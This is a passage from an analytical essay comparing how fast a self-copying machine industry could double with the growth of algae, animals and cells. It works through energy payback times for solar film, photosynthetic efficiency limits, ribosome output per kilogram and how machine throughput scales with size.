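Another reader, an engineer, had started his own estimate from a machine shop that could copy itself in about a year. His largest improvement came from making everything five times smaller, since most industrial processes speed up as machines shrink. Together with continuous operation and shorter-lived equipment, this cut his estimate of the doubling time to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way, and the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones. But the input-output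 tables leave out this possibility because they describe machines sized for human workers.

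## The view that biology's speed does not carry over to machinery

The fastest algae double in about two hours, while an automated industry using present methods would need about a year, more than 4,000 times as long. Some authors attribute much of this gap to lasting differences between cells and machines, which would make algae and flies poor guides to how fast an industry could double. They disagree about what this implies for industry. Binder dismisses algae as a model for an economy but calculates that a solar grid might double in weeks.

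### Cells start from easier materials

Cells build themselves from gases and dissolved molecules, and many also absorb finished parts such as amino acids. Machines need metals and silicon, which must be extracted from rock. One reader of Forethought's note compared a feeding animal to a robot that finds usable components everywhere, left by an ancient civilisation. The reader estimated that such an animal uses about 1 megajoule for each kilogram it grows, while making machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram.

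One of the note's authors replied that duckweed makes its own food and still doubles in days. The reader then divided feedstocks into three groups: living matter, gases and dissolved substances, and solid rock. The reader supposed that each group takes roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram as the one before.

The difference in energy per kilogram is smaller for particular materials. An alga has to store about 20 megajoules in each dry kilogram it makes from carbon dioxide. Binder's figures are 13 megajoules for a kilogram of steel, 37 for copper and 76 for aluminium, so steel takes less energy than algae do. The lightweight solar panel he designed for fast growth takes about 41 megajoules per kilogram, twice as much as the alga. Even at the reader's 100 megajoules, the difference is only fivefold.

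Rock's second disadvantage is that the useful element is often rare in it. Miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and grinding the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry does. But mining is such a small part of Binder's automated economy that even much poorer ores would slow that economy only a little.

Some living things do extract metal from rock. The Climate Biotech Podcast describes acid-loving microbes that live in heaps of copper ore and get their energy from its iron and sulfur. Conventional methods recover only 30–50% of the copper in the sulfide ores that miners increasingly depend on. But the microbes only dissolve the copper, and turning it back into metal takes electricity and a refinery.

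Machines might avoid most metals. Forethought argues in a footnote that the human body shows that humanoid robots could be made of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, in which case energy would limit their number before materials did. The footnote's 100 trillion robots would need nearly 1.3 trillion tonnes of carbon if each weighed 70 kilograms and contained as much carbon as a person. The atmosphere holds about 0.9 trillion tonnes. The sea holds about 40 times as much as the atmosphere, so there is enough carbon, but the robots' makers would have to process enormous amounts of seawater to get it.

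### Cells make everything in the same warm water

In his exchange of letters with Drexler, which Baum introduced, Smalley asked how a machine limited to water-based chemistry could ever make a radio, a laser or a fast computer memory. His objection also applies to using biology as a guide to industry in general, because cells cannot make anything that needs a furnace.

The physicist Richard Jones went further in *Right and wrong lessons from biology* (2006). He accepted that cells show complex machines a few nanometres across are possible, but argued that these machines depend on how matter behaves at that size in liquid water. For example, water drives the oily parts of a protein together, which helps the protein fold into shape without any tool to bend it. A car factory must move every part into position.

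Jones expected the truth to lie between two extremes. Some engineers, he wrote, think evolution should be easy to beat because it searched at random with poor materials, while other people treat biology as the limit of what nanotechnology can do. In *If biology is so smart* he gave a reason to think the answer depends on scale. Life had to solve the problem of molecular machines first, so evolution has had the longest time to improve them. Larger structures, such as eyes, had to use parts that had evolved for other purposes. If Jones is right, engineers have the least room to improve on the molecular machinery that makes bacteria so fast, and much more room to improve on anything the size of an animal.

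He also conceded that biology makes little use of some useful physics. Electrons rarely travel more than a few nanometres in living things, but all electronics depends on moving them much farther.

The best reply to the argument about water is that industry can run different processes in different places. A cell must keep all its parts at a temperature the most delicate can survive, while a country can run a steelworks at 1,600 °C and a chip factory at room temperature, and move materials between them.

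This arrangement adds some time. In Binder's solar economy, new furnaces and smelters need an extra week or two to warm up, because their linings crack if they heat too quickly. Refining copper or nickel takes about a week, since a stronger current would make the metal grow in spikes. The refining hardly matters, because those metals account for only about 4% of the energy that goes into the grid. The slow warming of furnaces matters more, but it adds only days to the doubling time.

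### An economy has to build things that algae do not

Binder says algae cannot generate electricity, keep a large structure stable or send energy over long distances. His solar design provides a way to estimate how much these functions lengthen the doubling time. The table starts with only the layers that absorb light, then adds the other things a grid needs. The times are the shortest doubling times the energy supply allows, averaged over day and night.

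| What has to be copied | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| Light-absorbing layers only | 1.4 hours |
| The whole panel | 20 hours |
| Panel, cables and voltage converter | 1.2 days |
| The same, with batteries and a 1,000 km power line | 7.2 days |
| The same, with the factories that make it all | 13 days |
| The same, with building delays | 16 days |

The time in the first row is close to the doubling time of the fastest algae. The two absorbing layers together are a thousandth of a millimetre thick and weigh about 5 grams per square metre. The rest of the panel's 100 grams consists mostly of parts that an alga in a pond doesn't need: plastic sheets that hold the panel together, coatings that keep out moisture and scratches, and steel staples that hold it down in the wind.

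So a thin film of solar material would not have to double more slowly than an alga, at least as far as energy is concerned. Most of the slowdown comes from making the film last outdoors and delivering its power, day and night, to a place far away. (The first row is an idealisation, since it leaves out the machines that would deposit the film.)

Binder thinks advanced nanotechnology would need the same heavy power lines and batteries as any other grid if it sent power across a country and stored it overnight. But if it did all its work where it collected its power, he cannot rule out an energy supply that doubles in several days.

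Another difference is that a culture of algae makes only more algae, while an economy also makes things for people. A co-author of Forethought's note pointed out in the comments that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long as the note's analysis implies. Binder expects owners to reinvest much more than they do now, because the supply of workers would no longer limit the use of machines. He estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

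### Whether complexity itself slows copying

Wiblin's worry that a complicated economy might need years to double rests on the trend toward slower doubling from microbes to mammals. Shulman attributed much of that trend to scarce food and slow learning, but his example of farmed chickens shows fast growth, not fast reproduction.

Pigs are a better example. A well-fed sow can have her first litter at about a year old and another every five months. If six daughters from each litter survive and breed in the same way, the herd doubles in less than four months. An adult sow weighs about 200 kilograms and has the complex organs of a mammal. A human population at its fastest takes about 18 years to double, nearly 60 times as long.

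The quarter-power law predicts a doubling time of about seven and a half months for a 60-kilogram animal, so humans double roughly 29 times more slowly than their size would suggest. The difference comes from long childhoods and single births, which a robot factory does not need.

Wiblin then asked in the 80,000 Hours interview why humans do not live for hundreds of years, if learning takes so many resources and a longer life would give more time to benefit from it. He and Shulman agreed that disease and other dangers would have killed most people long before they could benefit from bodies built to last. Shulman added that the food needed to run a learning brain could instead have gone into having more children. The slow breeding of large animals therefore partly reflects what evolution favored in a dangerous world, which makes it weaker evidence of how fast anyone could build a complicated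 body in a safe one.

Complexity does slow copying in another way, by adding more to copy. In the model cell of Abner and colleagues, each extra kind of enzyme adds a few seconds to the doubling time, and an extra kind of machine similarly adds to the work of copying an industry. But the one-year estimate for industry already includes this effect, because Binder's tables count the makers of chips and machine tools along with everyone else. Adding extra time for complexity to that estimate would count the effect twice, except where an industry's average hides a slow, unusual part.

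### An organism carries its own factory

A bacterium makes its parts within a thousandth of a millimetre of where it needs them. In Binder's solar economy, each material makes two or three journeys between the ground and the finished grid, and any waiting slows the economy's growth. A few days of waiting at each step would take longer than the day or two the materials spend in processing. Binder tested delays of up to 12 days per journey and found that all his grid designs could still double in about ten days to a month.

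Carrying a factory everywhere also has disadvantages. The reader who compared animals to robots with ready-made components pointed out that an excavator does not have to carry an oil refinery to make its fuel. Nearly all of its weight can be used for digging, and a repair shop can mend it when it breaks. A cell has to contain the machinery for every job it may need to do, and much of it is idle at any moment.

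Specialisation can help machinery reproduce faster. In the comments on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay about self-copying technology, one reader estimated that a machine shop working alone would need about five years to make another, even if difficult parts such as electronics came from outside. Much of that time would go into repetitive work such as making screws, which specialised factories produce by the million. The reader thought that the world economy could reproduce itself from raw materials much faster than a lone shop could.

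This estimate of five years is a rough guess, and another engineer assumed only one year for a self-copying shop. It still suggests that an industry spread over many sites can double faster than one that fits every process into a single building. Transport between sites lengthens the doubling time, but less than giving up specialised factories would.

### How the differences rank

An alga is the fairest organism to compare with a machine industry, because it also builds itself from raw materials using an outside source of energy. The table shows how much each difference between the two might lengthen the industry's doubling time relative to the alga's. The product has by far the largest effect.

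| Difference | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|
| What has to be built: protection, wiring, storage and power lines | About 120 times longer |
| Materials that take more energy per kilogram | 2–5 times longer |
| Separate factories, building delays and transport | 2–4 times longer |
| Processes that need incompatible conditions | Up to 1.2 times longer |
| Complexity as such | No clear extra effect |

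These factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. For example, Binder's energy figures for the grid already include the harder materials, and his building delays include the slow warming of furnaces. The numbers also describe an energy system, and nobody has made a similar calculation for vehicles or chip factories.

Together, the differences lengthen that energy system's doubling time from about an hour and a half to about 16 days. Present industry takes roughly twenty times longer still. Much of that further gap comes from designing equipment to last for decades and to suit human workers, and engineers could change both design choices without making machines more like cells.

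Critics of biological comparisons therefore have a strong case against doubling in hours but a much weaker one against doubling in weeks. Anyone defending doubling in days has to show that an economy could do without most of the wires, batteries and solid structures in the first row.

### Growing workers from biomass

Under the proposal to breed engineered flies and merge them into large biorobots, the bodies would multiply at an insect's speed and then build ordinary mines and factories. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes something similar, a social species that inherits instructions for making heavy machinery. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, enough for the plans of many nuclear power plants. According to the essay, the "spores" of such a species would multiply very quickly, even if the machines took longer.

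Nobody knows how to write the plans, though storing them would be easy. Biologists cannot yet design an animal from scratch, let alone one that assembles itself from millions of others. One of the essay's readers objected that the proposal requires much more than is known to be possible from real flies. The merging bodies might overheat, and flies do not learn the kinds of work an AI system would want done. Another reader suggested fitting the flies with microwave antennas so that a central AI could control them, which would solve the learning problem if it worked.

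Raw material is not the main obstacle. Ten billion biorobots of 100 kilograms each would weigh a billion tonnes, about as much as the straw the world's rice fields produce every year. At $165 a tonne, that straw would cost $165 billion. The proposal's author replied that the straw does not have to multiply. The valuable part of each fly is its cells, which carry DNA instructions for becoming part of something larger.

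One sceptic argued that the design would take a long time, because a fault in an animal may not appear until it has lived for weeks or months, whereas a programmer can find and fix a bug within hours. Breeding flies faster would not help, because the delay is the time between starting a new biorobot and its first useful work. If each test took three months, and each repair revealed the next fault, 20 rounds would take five years.

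The proposal's author hoped to replace most of these tests with computer simulations, after AI systems had done the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of research on them. The sceptic doubted that simulations would be reliable for creatures unlike any already measured. He argued that a weather model trained only on British data would forecast American weather badly, however clever its designers were. The author answered that good simulations would draw on basic physics and chemistry as well as biological data. No experiment has tested whether this works for a whole animal, and the sceptic has the stronger case for now. Davidson, who had raised the objection about merging, accepted some chance that industry would skip ordinary robots and go straight to small-scale biotechnology.

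Even a working biorobot design would speed up industry less than its author hoped. Robots are such a small part of Binder's fastest-growing economy that making them and all computers free would shorten its doubling time by only about three weeks. Biorobots could supply a huge workforce within months, but the smelters and power stations they built would still double about as fast as before, unless organisms could grow those too.

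## Whether sunlight limits machines as it limits plants

The doubling time of anything that runs on sunlight depends on its energy payback time, which is the energy needed to build a square metre of it divided by the energy that square metre collects each day.

Plants collect very little of the light that falls on them and solar panels collect far more, but panels usually take far more energy to make than plants do.

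### Where a leaf loses the energy

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, traced the energy in sunlight through a leaf and calculated the smallest possible loss at each step for the two main types of plant. C3 plants, such as wheat, rice, soybeans and trees, take up carbon dioxide directly with the enzyme Rubisco. C4 plants, such as maize and sugarcane, first concentrate the gas around the enzyme.

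| Energy left after each step | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Full sunlight | 100% | 100% |
| Light of usable wavelengths | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| All photons reduced to the energy of red ones | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Energy free to do chemical work | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Energy stored in sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| After photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| After respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

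Plants lose more than half the energy in sunlight at the first step, because their leaves can use only wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, roughly the visible range. A blue photon carries 75% more energy than a red one, but the leaf turns the surplus into heat before any chemistry starts. Because of thermodynamic limits, at most 63% of a red photon's energy can then do work.

A C3 leaf needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar. A C4 leaf needs twelve because concentrating the gas takes energy, but it more than makes up for this by avoiding photorespiration. In photorespiration, Rubisco binds oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, and the leaf has to use energy and release carbon dioxide to repair the damage. At 30 °C, a C3 leaf loses about half of its remaining energy this way. (One sentence in the paper gives 6.1% as the amount remaining, but that is the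 amount lost.) Every plant then burns at least 30% of its sugar to grow and stay alive.

The maximum for C3 plants depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the air. The same three researchers first published the two maxima in *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), which also reports that the C4 advantage disappears as carbon dioxide nears 700 parts per million, compared with about 420 today. Algae in water bubbled with carbon dioxide can avoid most photorespiration in the same way. If they lost nothing to photorespiration and still burned 30% of their sugar, their maximum would be about 8.8%.

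Yin and Struik (2015), in *Constraints to the potential efficiency of converting solar radiation into phytoenergy*, later lowered the estimates for the early steps by accounting for photons that the leaf absorbs but does not use and electrons used for other processes, such as processing nitrate. Before subtracting respiration losses, they estimated an efficiency of 6.0% for C3 leaves at 25 °C and 6.3% for C4 leaves, so the two types are almost equally efficient in mild weather.

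### What crops and ponds achieve

All these maxima apply to dim light. According to Zhu and colleagues, a healthy leaf stays near its best efficiency up to about a tenth of full sunlight. At half of full sunlight it may use as few as 25% of the photons it absorbs, and in full sunlight fewer than 10%.

An abstract from the International Biophysics Congress (2014) attributes this waste to competition. A wild plant or alga benefits from absorbing light it cannot use, because this deprives its neighbours of it. In a field or pond with a single crop, absorbing the excess only lowers the yield. Solar panels use bright light much better than plants do. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) puts a silicon panel's average efficiency over a year at about 95% of its efficiency in strong sun.

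The table gives the share of full sunlight that ends up in biomass.

| What grows | Period | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crops | Whole year | Up to 1% |
| Well-managed C3 crops | Growing season | 2.2% |
| Well-managed C4 crops | Growing season | 3.0% |
| The best grasses | Year or growing season | 3.8% |
| Algae in open ponds | Whole year | About 2% |
| Algae in bioreactors | Whole year | 3% |
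| Algae in bubbled bioreactors | Short peaks | 5–7% |

The first row and the two for bioreactors come from Blankenship and colleagues, and the rows for well-managed crops come from Yin and Struik. The estimates for crops differ partly because a field of annual plants is bare for much of the year. The two record grasses are an Amazonian species and *Miscanthus*, grown at 52° north. Zhu and colleagues report that each stored 7.8% of the visible light it intercepted, or about 3.8% of full sunlight. That is nearly two thirds of the C4 maximum, but most crops reach only about a third of theirs. Breeders have done little to close the gap, and *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency* (2015) found that genetic gains in efficiency, where there were any, were less than 0.7% a year.

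Algae ponds have improved faster. The US Department of Energy (2023) reported that the yearly average yield in its research programme rose from 11.7 grams per square metre a day in 2018 to 18.5 in 2022. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) report *Algal Biomass Production via Open Pond Algae Farm Cultivation* shows that the ponds reached this level by growing different species in different seasons. For 2023, NREL calculated 16.7 grams. If the ponds received an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, and a dry kilogram of algae holds 20 megajoules, the 2022 and 2023 yields correspond to efficiencies of 2.1% and 1.9%.

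Other ponds are no more productive. *Microalgal cell factories for bioenergy and climate action* gives a range of 10 to 25 grams a day and attributes the low yields to poor mixing, which leaves some cells in the dark and others in damaging light. *From Pond to Plate* says that open ponds rarely exceed 12.9 grams, although thin layers of algae flowing down a slope can produce 14.9 to 21.3. An efficiency of 3% is therefore a high estimate for algae grown outdoors.

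### What engineered photosynthesis could add

Field trials have shown that photosynthesis in crops can be made more efficient. Ten years ago, many researchers assumed that evolution and plant breeders had already brought it close to its limit. *Feeding from the sun* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rice with extra Rubisco yielded 8% more. Giving plants a photorespiration pathway that uses less energy raised yields further, by 17–29% in rice and 13–69% in potatoes, in trials over several years or sites.

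The largest gains have been shown only in a computer model of a soybean field. Long and colleagues calculate that the crop would take up 82% more carbon in a day if its cells had pyrenoids, the compartments in which algae concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco. The equivalent compartments from cyanobacteria would add 68%. Algae and cyanobacteria already have these compartments, so the change would help crops catch up with them but would not make algae any faster.

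Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 show larger gains. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-cycle CO2 fixation enhances growth and lipid synthesis in Arabidopsis thaliana*, gave a small laboratory plant a second carbon-capturing cycle that does not exist in nature. *Endowing plants with a dual-cycle heart to boost CO2 fixation* notes that net uptake of carbon dioxide doubled in ordinary air. Patil, Muthan and Sanjaya (2026), in *Not just Rubisco*, put the gain in biomass at two to three times.

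Researchers have also improved Rubisco itself. Clarksen (2026), in *Chloroplast genome editing boosts photosynthesis and plant growth*, reported that precise edits to the enzyme increased photosynthesis and biomass in the same laboratory species. *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* describes a version of the tobacco enzyme that works faster and binds carbon dioxide more readily, but its developers have not yet tested it in stable, fully transformed plants.

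These experiments do not show how a dense field of such plants would perform. But even if the second cycle doubled the efficiency of a well-managed C3 crop from 2.2% to 4.4%, the crop would collect less than a quarter of the energy that a good solar panel delivers from the same ground.

### How shading ends exponential growth

A few algae in a sunlit pond grow exponentially, because each new cell catches light that would otherwise reach the bottom. Once the cells absorb nearly all the light, a new cell can only take light from the others. The algae then grow linearly, gaining about the same mass every day however many cells there are.

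A simple model covers both phases. Let m be the dry mass of algae per square metre, G the most that the sunlight can add in a day, and k a measure of how much light each gram blocks. Then:

daily gain = G × (1 − e^(−k × m))

When m is small, this is close to G × k × m. The gain is proportional to the mass, so growth is exponential. When m is large, the gain is simply G. Solving for the time the layer takes to double gives:

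doubling time = ln(1 + e^(k × m)) / (G × k)

The next table assumes that algae store 3% of an average of 200 watts, which makes G about 26 grams a day. It also assumes that 10 grams of algae per square metre block 63% of the light, so k is 0.1.

| Algae per square metre | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 1 gram | 7 hours |
| 10 grams | 12 hours |
| 26 grams | 1 day |
| 100 grams | 3.8 days |
| 260 grams | 10 days |
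| 1 kilogram | 38 days |

The same alga takes over 100 times as long to double in the last row as in the first, purely because of crowding. The model assumes that light is steady and equally useful at every depth, so it leaves out the light that cells waste when it is bright and the cell's maximum growth rate.

Duckweed floats on the surface, but its leaves compete for light in the same way. If a mat with 50 grams of dry matter per square metre stored 2% of the sunlight, it would gain 17 grams a day and double in about three days. That is within the measured range of 1.3 to 4.5 days.

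Field crops show the linear phase clearly. Zhu and colleagues note that a crop's biomass often rises in a straight line with the total light it has intercepted. In the American Midwest, *Miscanthus* produced 60% more biomass than maize with almost the same efficiency. Its leaves covered the ground four weeks earlier in spring and lasted four weeks longer in autumn, so it spent more time growing at its full daily rate.

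A grower can keep algae in the exponential phase by spreading them over more water. A pond with 26 grams of algae per square metre could stock a second pond within a day, and those two could stock two more the next day. The total mass of algae would double daily, but the number of new ponds needed would double daily too.

Solar panels avoid shading each other if each new one goes on fresh ground, so a stock of panels can grow exponentially until the land runs out. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* puts the world's current power use at 20 trillion watts. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying that would take about half a million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Spain. Even if all land were equally sunny, the supply could double only about eight more times before panels covered it. After that, only more efficient panels or sites at sea and in space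 could increase the supply.

### One square metre of algae and one of solar film

Binder designed a thin solar film for fast growth that would resemble the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil more than a roof panel. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. He assumes that the film converts 25% of sunlight into electricity under test conditions and that dust, heat and wiring losses reduce this to 20% outdoors. With an average of 200 watts of sunlight, each square metre delivers 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day.

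The same square metre receives 17.3 megajoules of sunlight a day. Algae that store 3% of it gain 0.52 megajoules, or 26 grams.

| One square metre | Mass | Energy to build | Energy gained per day | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin layer of algae | 26 grams | 0.52 MJ | 0.52 MJ | 1 day |
| Thick layer of algae | 260 grams | 5.2 MJ | 0.52 MJ | 10 days |
| Binder's bare film | 100 grams | 4.1 MJ | 3.5 MJ | 1.2 days |
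| The film with local wiring and voltage conversion | 143 grams | 6.0 MJ | 3.5 MJ | 1.7 days |

The film takes twice as much energy per kilogram to make as algae, but it collects nearly seven times as much per square metre. It therefore recovers the energy used to make it almost as quickly as the thin layer of algae does, and about three times as quickly as a layer of algae of its own weight. If the film's output goes straight into making more film, the amount of film can double in 0.693 of that recovery time, or about 20 hours.

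The comparison slightly favours the film, because algae store their energy while the film delivers electricity that someone has to use at once. To account for this, Blankenship and colleagues assume that panels split water and store the energy as hydrogen, which existing equipment can do with up to 80% efficiency. If all of the film's output were stored this way, its payback time would rise from 1.2 days to 1.5, which is still close to that of the thin algae.

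Part of the film's advantage comes from how it divides up sunlight. Plants use two light-driven stages in series, and both absorb roughly the same colours. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that plants could be nearly twice as efficient if each stage used a different part of the spectrum. Binder's film splits the spectrum between an upper layer that absorbs visible light and a lower layer that absorbs the near-infrared light passing through.

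### What the film still has to prove

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, around 300 times as long as the film. The panels could last 25 years and generate 25 times the energy used to make them. In its single year of service, the film would generate about 300 times the energy used to make it. The figures for the film call for some suspicion because they are such a large improvement on an established industry.

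Much of the difference arises because most of a silicon panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades, which makes sense when people have to be paid to replace it. Robots could roll out new film every year. But the film design is only a calculation, and several parts of it are unproven at scale.

The absorbing layers are made of perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. Laboratory cells with two such layers have reached 28% efficiency, and Binder expects complete panels to reach 22–25%, so the 25% he uses is the top of his range. Using 22% would lengthen the payback time only from 1.2 days to 1.3.

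Moisture is a more serious threat, because it destroys perovskites. Aluminium oxide coatings have to keep it out for a year and account for nearly 30% of the energy in the film. Makers of flexible electronics now deposit such barriers very slowly, one layer of atoms at a time. Binder assumes faster methods will work as well.

An early failure would matter less the faster the stock of film grows. If the film doubled every day, hardly any of it would be a month old, so a film that failed after a month would be almost as good as one that lasted a year. If the whole power system took 16 days to double, about 27% of the film would be more than a month old, and losing it would noticeably slow growth.

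Weight has a larger effect. Binder holds the film down with 11 grams of steel staples per square metre. If wind and hail required a kilogram of material instead of 100 grams, at the same energy per kilogram, the payback time would rise to 12 days. That would be slower than the thick layer of algae, though still 30 times faster than silicon.

The film also needs caesium and iodine, which algae don't need as building materials. By Binder's figures, a system supplying 100 trillion watts, about five times present world energy use, would need more of both than known reserves contain. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

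### Whether energy favours the plant

None of these problems comes from a law of physics that favours leaves over panels. Most of the energy used to make the film goes into protecting it, and engineers might learn to do that with less material.

Both the film and the algae could also improve before reaching their physical limits. At the thermodynamic minimum for its materials, the film would take 1.2 megajoules to make and would collect that much energy in about nine hours. A 26-gram layer of algae would need about eight hours at the 8.8% maximum efficiency. Neither time is realistic, because factories and cells always waste some energy, but sunlight gives plants no important advantage over machines in principle.

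Blankenship and colleagues point out that solar panels cannot copy themselves, which is the plant's remaining advantage. When Binder includes the factories that make the solar film, the estimated doubling time is about a week, even for a grid that uses its power on the spot.

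## Whether machines can match cells in output per kilogram

Factories lengthen a solar grid's doubling time less if they make a lot of product for their own weight. The measure of this is mass-specific productivity, which is the mass of product a machine makes per unit of time, divided by the machine's own mass. Turned upside down, it gives a time:

time to make its own mass = mass of the machine / mass of product per unit of time

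A 10-kilogram printer that lays down 50 grams of plastic an hour needs 200 hours, or about eight days, to print its own mass. If it could make every part it contains, and each new part began adding to output as soon as it was printed, the stock of printers would double in 0.693 of that time, or about 139 hours.

### The ribosome as a yardstick

A bacterial ribosome has a mass of 2.5 million daltons, according to BioNumbers' *Mass of bacterial ribosome* (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). An average amino acid adds about 110 daltons to a protein, so a ribosome weighs as much as about 22,700 amino acids. *A stochastic model for simulating ribosome kinetics in vivo* reports that ribosomes in *E. coli* add about 15 amino acids a second when the cell grows slowly and 21 when it grows fast. At those speeds, a ribosome makes its own mass of protein in 18 to 25 minutes.

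The seven-minute limit on cell growth, which Krupovic and Koonin (2026) also cite in *The selfish ribosome*, accounts only for a ribosome's protein, not its RNA. About 20 minutes is the fairer figure to compare with a machine's doubling time.

Other ribosomes are slower. *Comprehensive quantitative modeling of translation efficiency in a genome‐reduced bacterium* gives translation rates of 5.6 amino acids a second for mammals and about 1.5 for *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium with very few genes. A mammalian ribosome weighs about 4.3 million daltons, so it takes nearly two hours to make its own mass in protein. The *Mycoplasma* ribosome takes about four hours, if it weighs as much as other bacterial ribosomes.

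The same study found that ribosome speed rises roughly in step with growth rate across *Mycoplasma*, *E. coli* and yeast. In both bacteria, each ribosome makes about two and a half times its own mass of protein in the time the whole culture takes to make its own mass. A ribosome's output per kilogram is therefore a good guide to how fast a cell doubles, but industry has no single machine whose output per kilogram is a similar guide to its doubling time.

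### What ordinary machines achieve

The table compares the ribosome with industrial equipment. The aluminium cell row comes from Binder's solar design, and the machine shop row from an estimate by the engineer Carl Feynman. The other industrial rows use round numbers typical of commercial equipment, so their times could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Machine | Mass | Output per hour | Time to make its own mass |
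|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial ribosome | 4 × 10⁻²¹ kg | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ kg of protein | About 20 minutes |
| Electric steel furnace | 1,000 tonnes | 120 tonnes of molten steel | 8 hours |
| Desktop plastic printer | 10 kg | 50 grams | 8 days |
| Injection moulder | 5 tonnes | 15 kg of plastic parts | 2 weeks |
| Car assembly line | 30,000 tonnes | 60 cars, or 90 tonnes | 2 weeks |
| Machining centre | 4 tonnes | 2 kg of finished metal parts | 12 weeks |
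| Aluminium cell | 202 tonnes | 92 kg of metal | 13 weeks |
| Machine shop run by robots | 6.25 tonnes | 1.5 kg of machinery | 25 weeks |
| Laser printer for metal | 1.25 tonnes | 0.1 kg | 17 months |
| Chip lithography machine | 180 tonnes | 1.3 kg of silicon wafers | 16 years |

The steel furnace's output per kilogram is within a factor of about 25 of the ribosome's, while the lithography machine's is some 400,000 times lower than the ribosome's. The furnace heats a whole batch at once, whereas a laser printer melts one spot at a time and a cutting tool removes metal along one line. Ribosomes also work one piece at a time, but their motions are so short that this hardly slows them.

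In 2004 Freitas and Merkle put the effective copying time of commercial 3D printers weighing 200–500 kilograms at one to three months. *Note on the Rate and Energy Efficiency Limits for Additive Manufacturing* reports that raw build rates then rose over a decade, by about tenfold for laser metal printing and more than a hundredfold for plastic extrusion. In its models, the speed at which heat can flow through the material accounts for both the gains and the remaining limits.

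Mass is a poor measure of a lithography machine's output, because the machine only adds a pattern to an existing wafer. The row's figure of sixteen years assumes that the machine exposes 200 wafers an hour, each weighing 128 grams, and that every wafer passes through it 20 times. That figure does not rule out fast growth, because machines contain very little silicon.

A simple sum shows how much a slow step matters. Suppose a share f of a system's mass has to pass through a step whose machines take a time t to make their own mass. To grow at a rate λ, each kilogram of the system needs λ × f × t kilograms of those machines. All the machines together can't weigh more than the system does, so the fastest possible growth gives:

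time for the system to make its own mass = f₁ × t₁ + f₂ × t₂ + f₃ × t₃ + …

If every part in a set of steel machines went through the furnace, the machining centre and an assembly line like the one in the table, the times would add up to about 98 days, including 83 for machining. The set would double in 68 days. If only a fifth of the mass needed precise machining, it would double in about three weeks. Lithography would add half a day if chips made up a ten-thousandth of the mass, and 40 days if they made up a hundredth.

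These calculations leave out mines, power, buildings and all delays, so they aren't estimates for an industry. They do suggest that melting steel takes very little time, and that most of the time goes into shaping a minority of parts precisely.

### Why an aluminium cell repays its energy before its mass

Aluminium smelting is a bulk process too, yet it is far slower than steelmaking. Binder had Claude size the lightest smelting cell that would last a year. It weighs about 202 tonnes:

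- 86 tonnes of concrete foundation
- 45 tonnes of carbon electrodes
- 27 tonnes of steel
- 25 tonnes of firebrick
- 14 tonnes of molten salt
- 5 tonnes of electrical conductors and other parts

The cell makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, so it takes 91 days to make its own mass, or 52 days excluding the concrete pad. It takes only 16 days to make metal that embodies as much energy as the cell itself, because building the cell takes 2.6 million megajoules and the metal it makes in a year embodies about 62 million.

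The two times differ because most of the cell consists of heavy material that takes little energy to make. An average kilogram of it takes 13 megajoules, compared with 76 for a kilogram of aluminium. The 16-day time matters more when a shortage of energy limits an industry's growth, while the 91-day time would matter more if the bottleneck were hauling and placing the materials.

Today's aluminium industry has an energy payback time of 38 days, so Binder's cell design is optimistic but not unrealistic. His figures for other plants follow roughly the same order as the table above: 12 days for nickel refining, 21 for copper refining and 151 for silicon power switches.

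The electrolytic cell is slow because it makes metal only where current passes between its electrodes, and the current per square metre is limited. It uses about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of metal and draws 1.3 megawatts. To make its own mass in 20 minutes, as a ribosome does, it would have to draw more than 8,000 megawatts, the output of about eight large nuclear reactors, which would destroy a block of carbon and salt that size.

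### Which processes speed up when machines shrink

Ordinary machines might produce more per kilogram if they were smaller, since large machines may be slow partly because of their size. The scaling law that Drexler applied to molecular arms also applies to metal cutting. The speed at which a cutting edge overheats in steel does not depend on the size of the part. If a part is one-fifth as long, wide and deep, and the tool takes cuts one-fifth as thick, it needs the same number of passes, but each pass is one-fifth as long, so the tool finishes in one-fifth of the time.

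A lathe built to one-fifth scale makes 1/25 as much product per hour as the full-size one but weighs 1/125 as much, so its output per kilogram is five times higher. The forces on it shrink in proportion to the cross-section of its metal, so it bends by the same fraction of its size as the full-size lathe.

| Process | Effect of making everything five times smaller |
|---|---|
| Cutting, drilling, bending and carrying | Five times the output per kilogram |
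| Heat soaking through a part | 25 times faster |
| Keeping a furnace hot | 25 times the heat loss per kilogram of contents |
| Waiting for a chemical reaction, such as curing | No faster |
| Electric motors | A fifth of the turning force the machine needs |
| Wind turbines | About 2.5 times the power per kilogram |

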